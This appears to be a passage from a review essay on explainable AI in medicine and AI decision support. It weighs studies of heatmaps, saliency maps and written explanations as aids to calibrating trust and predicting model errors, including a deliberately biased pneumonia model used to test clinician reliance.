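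The Hospitalist reported that each participant diagnosed two patients without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one after advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half the participants also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

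Without AI, participants' accuracy was about 73%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

If participants had recognized the bias and ignored the model, their accuracy would have stayed near 73%. The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 percentage points lost. Jabbour said the team had considered the explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was relying entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness.

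This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect clinicians from a biased model. The maps were not misleading, so the failure lay in how people used them. Accuracy fell further without the heatmaps, so the result is not evidence that they caused the harm. Afroogh and colleagues cite only the 9.1-point fall, which could wrongly suggest that they did. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might behave differently with real patients.

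The clinicians' task differed from the students' task in the husky experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The students knew about spurious correlations and had to answer questions about the classifier. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and the heatmap was one piece of information among many. People may be better at spotting a bad basis for a prediction when judging the model is their main task.

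Adding a saliency map to good predictions can bring little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

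Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured trust calibration case by case. In their study, 418 people in the United Kingdom each judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a saliency map made with integrated gradients. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far these judgments were from six indicators of the model's performance. For example, if someone's average trust was 70 and the model was right about 60% of the cases that person saw, their trust was 10 points away from the model's accuracy.

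Before the task, five groups received different information. One saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw both. The fifth also saw both, and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and the map, although the lesion was the same.

Only this disclosure reliably affected case-wise calibration, though unevenly. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it made a significant difference for three of the six indicators when participants rated trust, and for four when they estimated accuracy. Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no detectable difference.

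The particular set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration on average, while the information given beforehand explained about 3% more. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed differences in prediction quality. But some of this variation would arise even if they hadn't, because a person who always answered 70 would be well calibrated on a set with 70% accuracy and badly calibrated on one with 50%. The set also explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is better evidence that participants responded to what they saw.

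Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration steadily improved over the 15 cases, but this does not rule out that experience helps. Their attempt to model calibration over time did not produce reliable estimates, so the finding is based only on changes in trust. Participants also did not learn the correct diagnoses, which would have made it hard for them to discover when the model was wrong. Every participant saw a saliency map, so the study cannot show how the map affected calibration, if at all.

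### The dispute over explanations and reliance

According to Afroogh and colleagues, one of five false assumptions of explainable AI is that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They argue that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of evaluating its content. In one study they cite, people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebo explanations with no useful information. In another, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

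They criticize explanations that developers add to an opaque model for its end users, but accept that the same tools can help developers find faults. For users, they prefer testing and certification by experts. They compare this to acetaminophen, which people use safely because of clinical trials, although its mechanism is only partly understood. They also recommend interfaces that make people stop and check, for example by prompting them to consider why a recommendation might be wrong.

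Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, report more favourable results from quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems built on language models. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and chose a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. When the AI systems disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

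These results count against the claim that explanations never improve reliance, but they don't prove that the explanations caused the improvement. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, and systems that cite clues may also answer better or receive easier questions. When teams revised an answer, observers attributed 4.4% of the decisions to explanations and 54.8% to agreement between the AI systems. The game also made players commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Afroogh and colleagues recommend this kind of pause, and Ventura and colleagues note that it can reduce over-reliance by itself. The quiz players could also learn from the points they won or lost, unlike the participants in the skin-lesion study.

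Written explanations can make claims that readers can check, which may affect how much they rely on a prediction. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87%. The explanation for carbon contained sound reasoning but an arithmetic error. A reader can find the error by checking that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer must be element 7, nitrogen. This makes the explanation useful even if it does not faithfully describe the model's computation. A heatmap over a skin lesion usually gives the viewer much less to check.

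Afroogh and colleagues are right to reject the general assumption that adding an explanation calibrates trust, and Jabbour and colleagues' results support them for heatmaps in diagnosis. But Afroogh and colleagues go too far if they include explanations whose content users can verify. The best evidence for visual explanations comes from people who were examining the model itself, and it concerns whether to trust a model at all rather than how far to trust a single prediction.

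### Using explanations to predict errors automatically

A program could read the explanations instead of a person. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated this with classifiers that labelled product reviews positive or negative. They marked a random quarter of the input features as untrustworthy. A simulated user read LIME's explanation, subtracted the contribution of every marked feature, and rejected the prediction if this changed the predicted label.

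The same rule works on the toy classifier if someone marks the tag as untrustworthy. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the answer it gives, so a 35% probability of "object" means 65% confidence in "no object".

| Image | Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Does the answer change without the tag's contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged object | Object | 92% | Yes | Yes |
| Untagged object | No object | 65% | No | No |
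| Tag alone | Object | 88% | No | Yes |
| Neither | No object | 73% | Yes | No |

A system that passed every prediction below 70% confidence to a person would catch the error on the untagged object but accept the error on the tag alone. The explanation rule would do the reverse, and would also reject the correct answer for the tagged object, because it detects reliance on the tag rather than mistakes. Using both rules would catch both errors but still reject that correct answer.

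Ribeiro and colleagues found in simulations that LIME identified trustworthy predictions better than three other explanation methods for every classifier tested. But they counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing features marked as bad changed it, whether or not it was wrong. They also did not compare the explanations with the classifier's own probability. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can reveal dependence on known bad features, but it does not show that they predict errors better than the classifier's probability does.

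Gor and colleagues tested error prediction more directly by measuring 57 properties of the written explanations and checking how well each one predicted whether the AI's answer was right. The best predictor was a language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which predicted correctness 76% of the time. Players' choices depended more on superficial signs, such as whether the explanation contained quotations, so a program could use information that people overlook.

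When teams based a decision on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 76% for explanations because the tasks were different. The 76% is the accuracy of predicting whether individual answers were correct, and always predicting "correct" would have been right for about 59% of them. The 52.3% covers only the few decisions in which teams relied on confidence, often to choose between systems whose scores were not on a common scale. The language model that rated the explanations may also have known some of the answers.

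Other uncertainty estimates use the network's activations and need no attribution. The reliability score in the skin-lesion study compares an image's activations, layer by layer, with those of the most similar training images. A low score means the image is unlike what the network learned from, so its prediction warrants more caution. In one case, the reliability score was only 11, but the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the saliency map overlapped with an expert's outline by 90%, so checking only the map would have given no reason for concern.

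A reliability score based on how closely an input resembles the training data can be misleading when there is a confounder. If most training images of a class carry a tag, a new image with the tag may look familiar and score highly, even though the tag is a bad reason for the answer. An attribution could reveal the tag, provided someone had marked it as irrelevant.

Researchers could test whether attribution maps add anything to ordinary uncertainty estimates by using images from a new site, where the confounder no longer predicts the label. They would measure how well temperature-scaled confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, then measure again after adding a score computed from the maps. However convincing the maps looked, they would be useful for this purpose only if they improved the separation.
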